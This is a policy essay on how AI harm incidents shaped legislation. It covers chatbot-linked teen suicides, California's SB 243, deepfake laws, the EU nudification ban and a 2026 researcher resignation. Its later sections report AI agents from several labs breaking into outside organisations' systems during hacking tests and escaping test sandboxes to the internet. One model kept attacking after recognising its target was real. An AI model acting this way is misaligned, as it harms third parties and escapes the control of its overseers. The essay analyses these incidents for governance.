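The FTC was probably responding to more than the Raine family's lawsuit. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that Melissa Holyoak, one of the three commissioners, had already called for a study of companion chatbots and children's mental health. On August 14, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Forty-four attorneys general wrote to AI companies about child safety on August 25, the day before the Raines sued. The commissioners approved the inquiry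 3 to 0 under a power that, according to the FTC (2025), authorises studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose". The companies had to answer the FTC's questions but did not have to change their products.

### Forty-eight days to SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, on October 13, 2025. That was 48 days after the Raines sued, only two weeks longer than Sarbanes-Oxley took to become law after the WorldCom news. The Decoder's *California passes first U.S. law regulating AI companion chatbots* (2025) reported that several suicides had prompted the law. Bellan (2025), in *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots*, wrote more cautiously that the bill "gained momentum" after Adam Raine's death.

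The lawsuit cannot have prompted the bill, because Senator Steve Padilla introduced it on January 30, 2025, when Adam Raine was still alive. FastDemocracy's *Companion chatbots* (2025) shows that the state Senate passed it on June 3 and an Assembly committee approved it 9 to 1 on July 15. Three days after the lawsuit, the Assembly's appropriations committee approved it 13 to 1. The bill already had little opposition in committee before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit could have reduced that opposition only slightly.

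The 48-day interval after the Raines sued mostly reflects California's legislative calendar. The session ended in mid-September, and October 13 was the governor's deadline for signing or vetoing the year's last bills. If the Raines had sued in early July, the interval would have been about 100 days, but the lawsuit might have had just as much influence.

Setzer's death is more likely to have caused the bill. Senator Steve Padilla introduced it 100 days after Garcia's lawsuit and held a press conference with her to call for its passage. According to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, Garcia testified for it at several hearings. The bill became law 356 days after she sued.

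The Raine case could still have affected the bill's last six weeks, but it did not lead legislators to strengthen the text. Padilla evidently thought the case would help, since he wrote to every member of the legislature about it in August. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243* (2025) lists a round of amendments on September 4, nine days after the lawsuit, and the bill left the Assembly weaker than it entered. Earlier drafts had required regular outside audits and restricted the reward techniques that keep users coming back, but the final text dropped both provisions. SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025) reported that some child protection groups ended up opposing the bill alongside parts of the technology industry.

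The lawsuit may have mattered more to the governor. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the bill might amount to a total ban. Vetoing both bills would have been awkward with the death of a Californian teenager in the news. This is a guess, and Newsom might well have signed SB 243 without the lawsuit, since the bill was mild and had passed 59 to 1 and 33 to 3.

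New York's law also suggests that states did not need the Raine case to act. The state enacted rules for AI companions in May 2025, three months before the lawsuit, including a requirement to respond to signs of suicidal thinking.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is a modest law. It requires a companion chatbot's operator to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Garcia said after the signing that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a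 child about suicide, but the law only requires companies to have a protocol and does not guarantee that it works.

### Federal bills on minors and chatbots

Members of Congress have written several chatbot bills since the September 2025 hearing, but none had become law by late October 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, six weeks after the parents testified. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to verify users' ages, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. Hawley told the Judiciary Committee that the bill was the Senate's response to suicides linked to AI companions, according to Northwestern University's Medill news service. The committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026.

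The Senate Commerce Committee approved two milder bills on August 5, 2026. The CHATBOT Act would require parental consent for teenagers' accounts, let parents oversee those accounts, and make companies notify parents if a child with a linked account seems suicidal. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot may keep memories of a child's conversations. The committee approved both by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. It first removed families' right to sue from the privacy bill, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

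In June, the House passed a children's online safety package that included parental controls for chatbots. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a late compromise that lets states keep stricter laws. The House and Senate had not settled their differences by October 28. That day, Levy wrote for the Associated Press that Congress was "doing little" to regulate AI (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Any bill that does not pass will lapse on January 3, 2027.

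States have done far more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures this year. In September, Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they addressed those risks and submit to an independent audit. On October 28, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to minors. The state's attorney general will be able to seek damages or have a chatbot shut down. Levy also reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under existing consumer protection laws.

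### School deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

In October 2023, a boy in Aledo, Texas, used an AI tool to turn photographs of female classmates into fake nudes and spread them on Snapchat. The family of one of the girls, 14-year-old Elliston Berry, tried for months to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, and the company did so after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Also in October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys there had made similar images. One of the girls, Francesca Mani, also 14, began campaigning for a law.

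Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The act makes publishing intimate images of someone without consent a federal crime, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it unanimously that December, but it was dropped from a year-end spending deal. The senators reintroduced it in January 2025. Melania Trump began supporting it publicly in March, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on May 19, about 19 months after the incidents.

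The influence of the school cases is easier to trace than that of the Raine lawsuit. The sponsor had dealt with one of the victims, and the 48-hour rule addresses exactly what went wrong for her. But the idea of a federal law on sexual deepfakes was older than these cases. Joseph Morelle, a House Democrat, had introduced a bill on the subject in May 2023, and most states already banned sharing real intimate images without consent. Fake images of Taylor Swift that spread on X in January 2024 also drew attention to the problem. The first lady's support probably helped in the House, where the sponsor's bill had stalled the year before.

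### Grok and the EU ban

Around the end of December 2025, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Much of the early response used powers that governments already had. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within about two weeks, and British, Californian and EU authorities had opened investigations by the end of January.

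The EU also had a bill in progress, the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to amend the AI Act, mainly by postponing its duties for high-risk AI systems. The proposal did not ban "nudification" apps, which make fake nudes of real people, but by March 2026 both the European Parliament and the member states had added a ban to their versions. The amended law took effect on July 27, and the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on December 2, 2026.

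This is better evidence of an effect than the 48 days in California, because the text changed after the scandal and the change addressed what Grok had done. The ban's supporters were also lucky with the timing, because the omnibus had a deadline that a separate bill on nudification would not have had. The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, and negotiators had to finish the omnibus by then to postpone them.

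| Event | Law | Time from event to law | Was the proposal older than the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer lawsuit, October 22, 2024 | SB 243, signed October 13, 2025 | 356 days | No |
| Raine lawsuit, August 26, 2025 | SB 243, signed October 13, 2025 | 48 days | Yes, by seven months |
| School deepfakes, October 2023 | Take It Down Act, signed May 19, 2025 | About 19 months | Not this bill, but a related one was |
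| Grok images, from late December 2025 | EU nudification ban, in force July 27, 2026 | About 7 months, and 11 until it applied | The bill was, but not the ban |

The case with the shortest interval in the table also has the weakest causal claim, because an event that happens when a bill is nearly finished will seem to have produced a law very quickly.

### Why legislators acted

Parents of the victims came to Washington repeatedly. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, reports that parents watched the Judiciary Committee approve the GUARD Act. The Washington Times (2026) reports that other parents rallied at the Capitol on May 12, where Cruz promised that his Commerce Committee would advance children's safety bills. The committee did so 85 days later. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed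 at Protecting Children Online*, describes parents at that meeting holding placards with pictures of their dead children. Nobody can organise a comparable rally of people whom a future AI system might injure, because they can't yet be identified.

Sympathetic victims are not enough to get a bill passed, however. The Kids Online Safety Act has had them since 2022 and still has not passed, while the Take It Down Act got through Congress less than a year after it was first introduced. The most obvious difference is in what the bills require of companies. A platform can comply with the Take It Down Act by removing particular images when someone complains, but the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act could affect how it designs its whole service. Newsom's decisions in October 2025 fit this pattern, since he signed the narrower of two chatbot bills motivated by the same victims.

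Legislators could also borrow familiar legal tools, such as copyright law's existing procedure for demanding that websites take material down. The chatbot lawsuits rely on old theories about dangerous products, which Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists as defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. A court can apply these without ruling on the long-term risks of AI. In March 2026, Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* suggested that such lawsuits could push Congress to set federal standards before judges do so through their rulings.

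Organised opposition to deepfake legislation was weak. Meta, Google, Snap, TikTok and X all supported the Take It Down Act, and the main critics were civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which feared that people would use false complaints to remove lawful speech. Chatbot legislation met stronger opposition. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley said the industry had run a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign" against his bill. Privacy and civil liberties groups also objected that its language was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

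Companies have often preferred to shape chatbot bills rather than fight them openly. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their main products exempted from the rules. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found similar wording in bills across six states. In Arizona's version, some protections covered only "an account holder who is a minor", which would exclude a child using a free chatbot without an account. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which had welcomed SB 243, called such provisions a "technical loophole". SB 243 has a similar problem because its extra protections apply only when the operator knows the user's age.

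### What the laws leave out

These laws protect children and victims of image abuse, but they do very little about catastrophic risk. SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and excludes those used only for customer service, productivity or technical assistance. Neither the Take It Down Act nor the EU's nudification ban prohibits a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, or AI agents from breaking into other organisations' computers, as some did in summer 2026.

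The laws are narrow even on present harms. Liu quotes the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner groups, who said the Senate bills would not set enforceable rules on transparency, discrimination or personal data for people of all ages. A law about minors also largely does not cover a chatbot that causes delusions in a 40-year-old.

### Whether narrow laws help or hinder wider ones

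Supporters of wider AI regulation disagree about whether to welcome such laws. Some think they build capacity for later regulation. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argued that people worried about present harms and people worried about advanced AI can support the same policies for different reasons. They warned that both groups would lose influence if they treated policymakers' attention as a fixed quantity to fight over. They also thought that existing rules, though not always transferable, often give governments a second-best tool for new problems. Padilla similarly predicted that SB 243 would become "the bedrock for further regulation".

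California's record since then partly supports his view. Legislators dropped independent audits from SB 243 in 2025, but the law Newsom signed a year later included them. Advocacy groups can also reuse what they have built. *Regulating AI in the States* (Beller, 2025) describes a Public Citizen campaign that covers both election deepfakes and AI companions and works with lawmakers in nearly every state. The eight states suing OpenAI will learn how to get internal documents from an AI company, which would be useful in a case about a more dangerous failure.

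But much of the new capacity is poorly suited to dealing with catastrophic risk. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, whose staff have no reason to learn how to test a model for hacking ability. Similarly, an auditor who can judge whether a chatbot is safe for a 12-year-old may know nothing about biological weapons.

The opposing view is that narrow laws use up the political will for wider ones. Committees have limited time, and a member who has voted to protect children from chatbots can tell voters that Congress has dealt with AI. A weak law may also make a stronger one harder to pass later. An advocate writing as slowtechrevolution made this objection to a child safety bill in Colorado, calling it "worse than doing nothing" in *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*. The advocate testified there beside Cynthia Montoya,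 whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after using chatbots. Bad laws could also cause a backlash. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) already describes a legislative "reflex" and warns of moral panic and a patchwork of state rules, though its publisher is a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation.

So far there is little sign that chatbot bills have crowded out bills on catastrophic AI risks in the states. Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks, two weeks before SB 243. New York enacted its first companion chatbot rules and the RAISE Act in the same year. Both states pass many technology laws, however, so one would least expect bills to compete for time there. Congress is a better test, and it has passed neither kind of law. In Europe, the same act banned nudification apps and postponed the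 high-risk duties by more than a year. The Commission had proposed the delay before the Grok scandal, so although the combination looks like a trade, the ban can at most have made the delay easier to vote for.

The greater danger to wider rules may come from federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state ones. In 2026 the Trump administration proposed a framework that would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but leave states their general powers over fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner thinks that even state AI laws protecting minors could face challenges under it. SB 53 would be much more vulnerable, because it fits none of the exceptions. If Congress accepted the framework, leaving child safety to the states would be the concession that made it possible to override their rules on catastrophic risk.

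## The break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026

The new laws on chatbots and deepfakes did not cover break-ins by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each admitted that agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These were harm incidents, as the chatbot deaths were, but the victims were companies. Governments had been worrying about AI's hacking ability since April, when Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous to release widely, so some of what governments did that summer would have happened without the break-ins.

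### Claude Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. This was a capability announcement, since the harm Anthropic warned of had not happened. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group from a private online forum gained access without permission on the day of the announcement and kept using the model, though reportedly not for hacking.

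President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, but he called off the ceremony after technology executives had already gathered at the White House (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). He said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He had taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other people in the industry, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Trump signed a revised order on June 2. Mitchell describes the May version as broader, while Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the two as similar.

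The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine the models with the strongest hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, with the help of classified tests. The order states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The order bound agencies, several of which had 30 days to start improving the government's own cyber defences, but it required nothing of AI companies.

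The order doesn't mention Mythos or Anthropic, and refers only to "new national security considerations". Lawyers who wrote about it were nearly as general. Cooper and colleagues wrote that it came "in the wake of" reports about models that could find and exploit security flaws at scale, and Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, mentioned "heightened attention" to the same abilities. A blogger, binarybreakaway (2026), however, traced the order directly to Mythos in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*.

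The order's contents make that link plausible. Hacking is almost the only AI danger it addresses, and its plan for the government and developers to choose early users together resembles the way Anthropic released Mythos. The order was also an unusual step for an administration that boasts, in the same document, of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. Mythos was probably the main reason for the order, although a statement from someone who drafted it would be stronger evidence than these similarities.

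The administration also used export controls, a compulsory power, that spring or early summer, and fully lifted them on June 30. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) on August 4, several senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, but objected that nobody outside it could tell what standards it used to decide that an advanced AI model threatened national security.

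European officials asked for months to examine Mythos themselves before Anthropic agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, pointed out that complying with such requests would become mandatory only once the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its full powers in August (Pisonero Hernández, Agence Europe). So before anyone had heard of a break-in, Washington was designing a testing framework and Brussels was a few weeks away from being able to enforce its rules.

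### What the companies admitted

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had compromised its systems, but it did not know whose agent was involved. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were responsible and that it had been testing them for hacking ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and another was a more capable prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents had obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and credentials for its internal messaging. OpenAI added a week later that they had also entered four accounts on four other services.

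OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. At one, Claude extracted credentials and accessed a database that held several hundred rows of data. Another was a security company. Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

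On August 5, Meta also disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked one company. Meta did not name the company, or say which systems the model had entered or whether it had exposed any data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*.

| Disclosed | Whose agents | Who was affected | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Hugging Face, and accounts on other services | Its models got around its controls |
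| July 30 | Anthropic | Three unnamed organisations | A misunderstanding with a testing partner, and too little monitoring |
| August 5 | Meta | One unnamed company | A testing partner's error |
| September 18 | Google | Three companies | The model believed their systems were part of the test |

The companies accepted different amounts of blame. Reuters (2026) reported that Meta attributed its case to Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic's cases involved the same firm, but Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but it conceded that one older model had kept attacking after recognising that its target was real.

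OpenAI admitted more over time. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It also disclosed that in late May an internal team had seen agents getting onto the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July had not understood how serious this was, and the tests resumed.

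Agents had been breaking into real systems since at least April, but counting the cases by disclosure date makes them look like a sudden outbreak in late July. Companies found several of the cases only because OpenAI's admission prompted them to look. That admission was a focusing event for Anthropic, at least, which began its review within two days.

The Hugging Face breach only partly meets Birkland's definition. It was sudden and, at the time, rare, and unlike Altman's dismissal, it involved an actual intrusion on someone outside the company. But the public and officials did not always learn of the cases at the same time. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told the European Commission before they told the public.

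News organisations in several countries covered OpenAI's admission within a day. Fortune (2026) called it "stunning", and in Germany *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) drew on three news agencies. We cannot calculate a half-life for the coverage without weekly counts, and one would be hard to interpret because new disclosures kept renewing coverage until late September. Unlike much of the coverage of Altman's dismissal, this coverage was about AI safety, because news of agents hacking a company almost inevitably raises the question of whether people can control them.

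### Letters from Congress and a framework already due

The first letter from Congress was dated July 31, ten days after OpenAI's admission. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked Altman for a briefing. They were concerned that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed to notice in real time (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

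More letters followed in August, mostly from Democrats. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta contained its models and how it authorised weaker guardrails during tests. Representative Greg Casar of Texas led 28 members in demanding more information from OpenAI, including logs of its agents' actions, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). A letter sent the same day, August 10, urged Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings "immediately" with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the breach a "historic inflection point" and complained that AI companies faced no binding federal safety standards.

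These letters had little force. OpenAI answered Casar on August 31, largely by referring him to material it had already made public, such as a conference presentation and a blog post. Casar replied that this was "insufficient" because the company still had not released the logs. As a member of the minority party, he could not compel the company to release them. Congress appears to have held no hearing on the break-ins by the end of August.

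Senate scrutiny increased in the second week of September. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about new evidence that the agents' activity had been "more sprawling and significant" than OpenAI had disclosed, and had included taking over public websites to coordinate. He was also troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditors. The next day, 51 days after OpenAI's admission, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the breach through a subcommittee that oversees disaster management. He sent Altman 16 questions and gave him until October 1 to answer, according to TechSpot.

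The June order set the August 1 deadline for the White House's voluntary testing framework about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach became public. The deadline was therefore not a reaction to the breach, although it fell only 11 days after OpenAI's admission.

The breach also exposed a gap in the framework, which was meant to give the government access to a model shortly before its developer released it to trusted partners. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the government would have had no occasion to examine it even if OpenAI had volunteered for everything in the order. Another section of the order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. American computer crime law generally requires intent, so this section also helps little when an agent breaks in without being told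 to. The clearest sign that the break-ins had influenced the framework would be an extension to models that companies use only internally.

### The European Commission's questions

The European Union had more legal power than Washington. On August 2, 12 days after OpenAI's admission, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Legislators had set that date years earlier, but the timing still affected how people saw the new rules. Commission officials presented the incidents as proof that developers needed to monitor their models, and Fortune (2026) introduced the new enforcement team as arriving "on the heels of shocking AI safety failures".

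The European Commission first relied on information that companies volunteered. By early September it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, its first regulatory step under these powers. Virkkunen later said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation, and how providers monitored the use of their models. On October 9, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on AI to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models.

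Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike a letter from Casar, these requests are backed by fines. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that refusing to answer, or giving misleading answers, "is finable on its own".

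On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The break-ins had therefore come closer to producing binding action in Brussels than anywhere else, but had not yet produced any.

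### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply. It exempts "research, testing and development" on models that a company has not yet put on the market or into service, and all the break-ins happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the act in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) as "product legislation", built around the moment when something goes on sale. On that view, regulators have no role in a company's laboratory tests of a model it has not released.

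However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and one can argue that the tests became real-world tests as soon as the agents entered somebody else's computers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex (2026) that the act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that escapes. But the drafters were presumably thinking of tests that companies choose to run in the real world, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic chose to run one.

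The Commission also told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and told Soares that developers must manage systemic risks from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If so, the violation would be the company's failure to assess risks beforehand, and the status of the test itself would matter less.

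The exemption should also protect some models less than others. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market in July, and OpenAI says its agents copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. The prototype did most of the damage, but a regulator who wanted a safer first case could begin with Sol. The regulator could also base a case on a missing report. Soares writes that, by Brussels' own account, OpenAI failed to file a report the act required about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

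Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, said the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately was "not enough for legal certainty". He wanted the Commission to say how it interprets the exemption, and thought the act would need amending if the broad reading was correct. Such an amendment would be strong evidence that the break-ins had changed the law.

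Even a favourable ruling might not help much. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex that fines are the AI Office's strongest power and that it cannot keep a model off the European market. Soares and Brando Benifei, the act's co-negotiator, say that the office can restrict or recall a model. The act's text seems to support them, but a recall is a poor remedy when the company never released the model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested that regulators could restrict models' internet access until a company had fixed its safety problems. That restriction would at least apply to the next test.

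### Why a resignation seemed to alarm Congress more

Congress noticed the break-ins but did not treat them as urgent. It appears to have reacted more visibly to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September and to warnings from other AI researchers. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) described "rapidly escalating concern on Capitol Hill" about existential dangers and attributed it to the warnings. The investigation of the July breach began only that week. However, two subcommittee leaders from opposing parties had requested a briefing within ten days of OpenAI's admission, and dozens of House members had signed a letter during the summer break.

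One reason is that the harm was hard to picture. OpenAI's first statement used terms such as "zero-day vulnerability" (a flaw that the software's maker does not know about), and few legislators could have judged from it how serious the incident was. Nobody had died or lost their savings. Hugging Face, the best-known victim, did not complain. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and argued for wider access to AI for people defending computer systems. The organisations that Anthropic's and Meta's models had entered remained anonymous. No victim spoke publicly about being harmed, as Megan Garcia had in the chatbot debate, whereas a researcher who resigns can explain his fears on television in a sentence.

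The companies also decided when most of the facts came out. Fortune (2026) reported that two days after OpenAI's admission, the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the breach, and the company gave no date for a fuller account. The full report came five weeks after the first announcement, while Congress was away. Meta and Anthropic could describe their cases as mistakes in setting up a test, much as the nuclear industry had described Three Mile Island as a success for its safety systems. But company control explains only part of the difference. Hugging Face had gone public before OpenAI did, and OpenAI itself chose the words "warning shot", which are about as alarming as anything its critics wrote.

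The congressional calendar probably mattered at least as much. The House normally leaves Washington in late July and returns after Labor Day, which fell on September 7 in 2026. Members can sign letters from home, but committees seldom hold hearings in August. The recess is a weaker explanation for the Senate, whose committees were still approving children's online safety bills on August 5, two weeks after OpenAI's admission. But two weeks is short notice for a hearing, and those bills were already written, while no bill on AI agents was waiting for a vote.

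The researchers gave their warnings in the first week after Labor Day. Members of Congress had just returned, they had OpenAI's full report from two weeks earlier, and Blumenthal was writing about new evidence of what the agents had done. Any of these could have prompted an investigation of the breach. TechSpot reports that "new, disturbing evidence" prompted Hawley's investigation, but his letter to Altman also cites the researchers who had spoken out that week. He may have needed both, because the researchers were warning about a future loss of control and the break-ins were the closest thing to an example so far.

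## An Anthropic resignation and the Senate, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned on September 8, 2026, and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action on AI. Three weeks later, Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled. The episode is a useful test of whether a governance crisis can change a law, because senators were already working on the bill in July and reporters followed the talks closely.

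Coxon's resignation counts as a governance crisis only in the wide sense. He was a researcher who worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He was not one of Anthropic's leaders, and his departure did not start a fight over control of the company. It was more like the OpenAI departures of 2024 than Altman's dismissal.

### September 8 to 16

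Coxon announced his resignation on X the day after Labor Day. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He had spent three years at the two companies, the last four months at Anthropic. He gave up his equity by leaving and said he was quitting the industry.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under. He did not claim it was fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

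The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. The report also mentioned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of their tests that summer, so many people would have read about the resignation and the breakouts together.

Unlike Frances Haugen, Coxon published no internal documents. His most quoted claim was that his colleagues "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several people at the company confirmed this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had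 no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

These endorsements probably mattered as much as the resignation. Critics could easily have dismissed Coxon as a newcomer who had lasted four months, but Hubinger, who was in charge of the work Coxon was criticising, would have been much harder to dismiss that way. Stanciuc calls Hubinger a "serving executive", but he heads a research area and is not one of the people who control the company, so his support does not make the episode a governance crisis in the strict sense.

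On September 9, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to act before it adjourned. "The AI policy window is open, for now," he wrote, using Kingdon's term.

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members had called for urgent action by Friday, most of them Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Many of these calls were social media posts, which take even less effort than a letter, and Solender described lawmakers as still at the "concepts of a plan" stage. Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent.

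Congress was still in its August recess when most of these members spoke out. The House returned the following week for its last four days in session before the November elections. Members were away both times, so the recess is a weaker explanation for the quieter response to the break-ins in July and August. It still helps explain why no committee had held a hearing.

Leaders of some of the largest AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slowing AI development. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that AI-related stocks fell worldwide on Monday, September 14. The fall shows that investors took the calls seriously, but it is weak evidence of how Congress will act. In 2002, by contrast, the market had been falling for months and voters had lost retirement savings.

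President Trump replied the same day that the government already had enough power over technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign a new law. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson had planned a vote that week on a data centre bill and gave no sign that he wanted anything broader.

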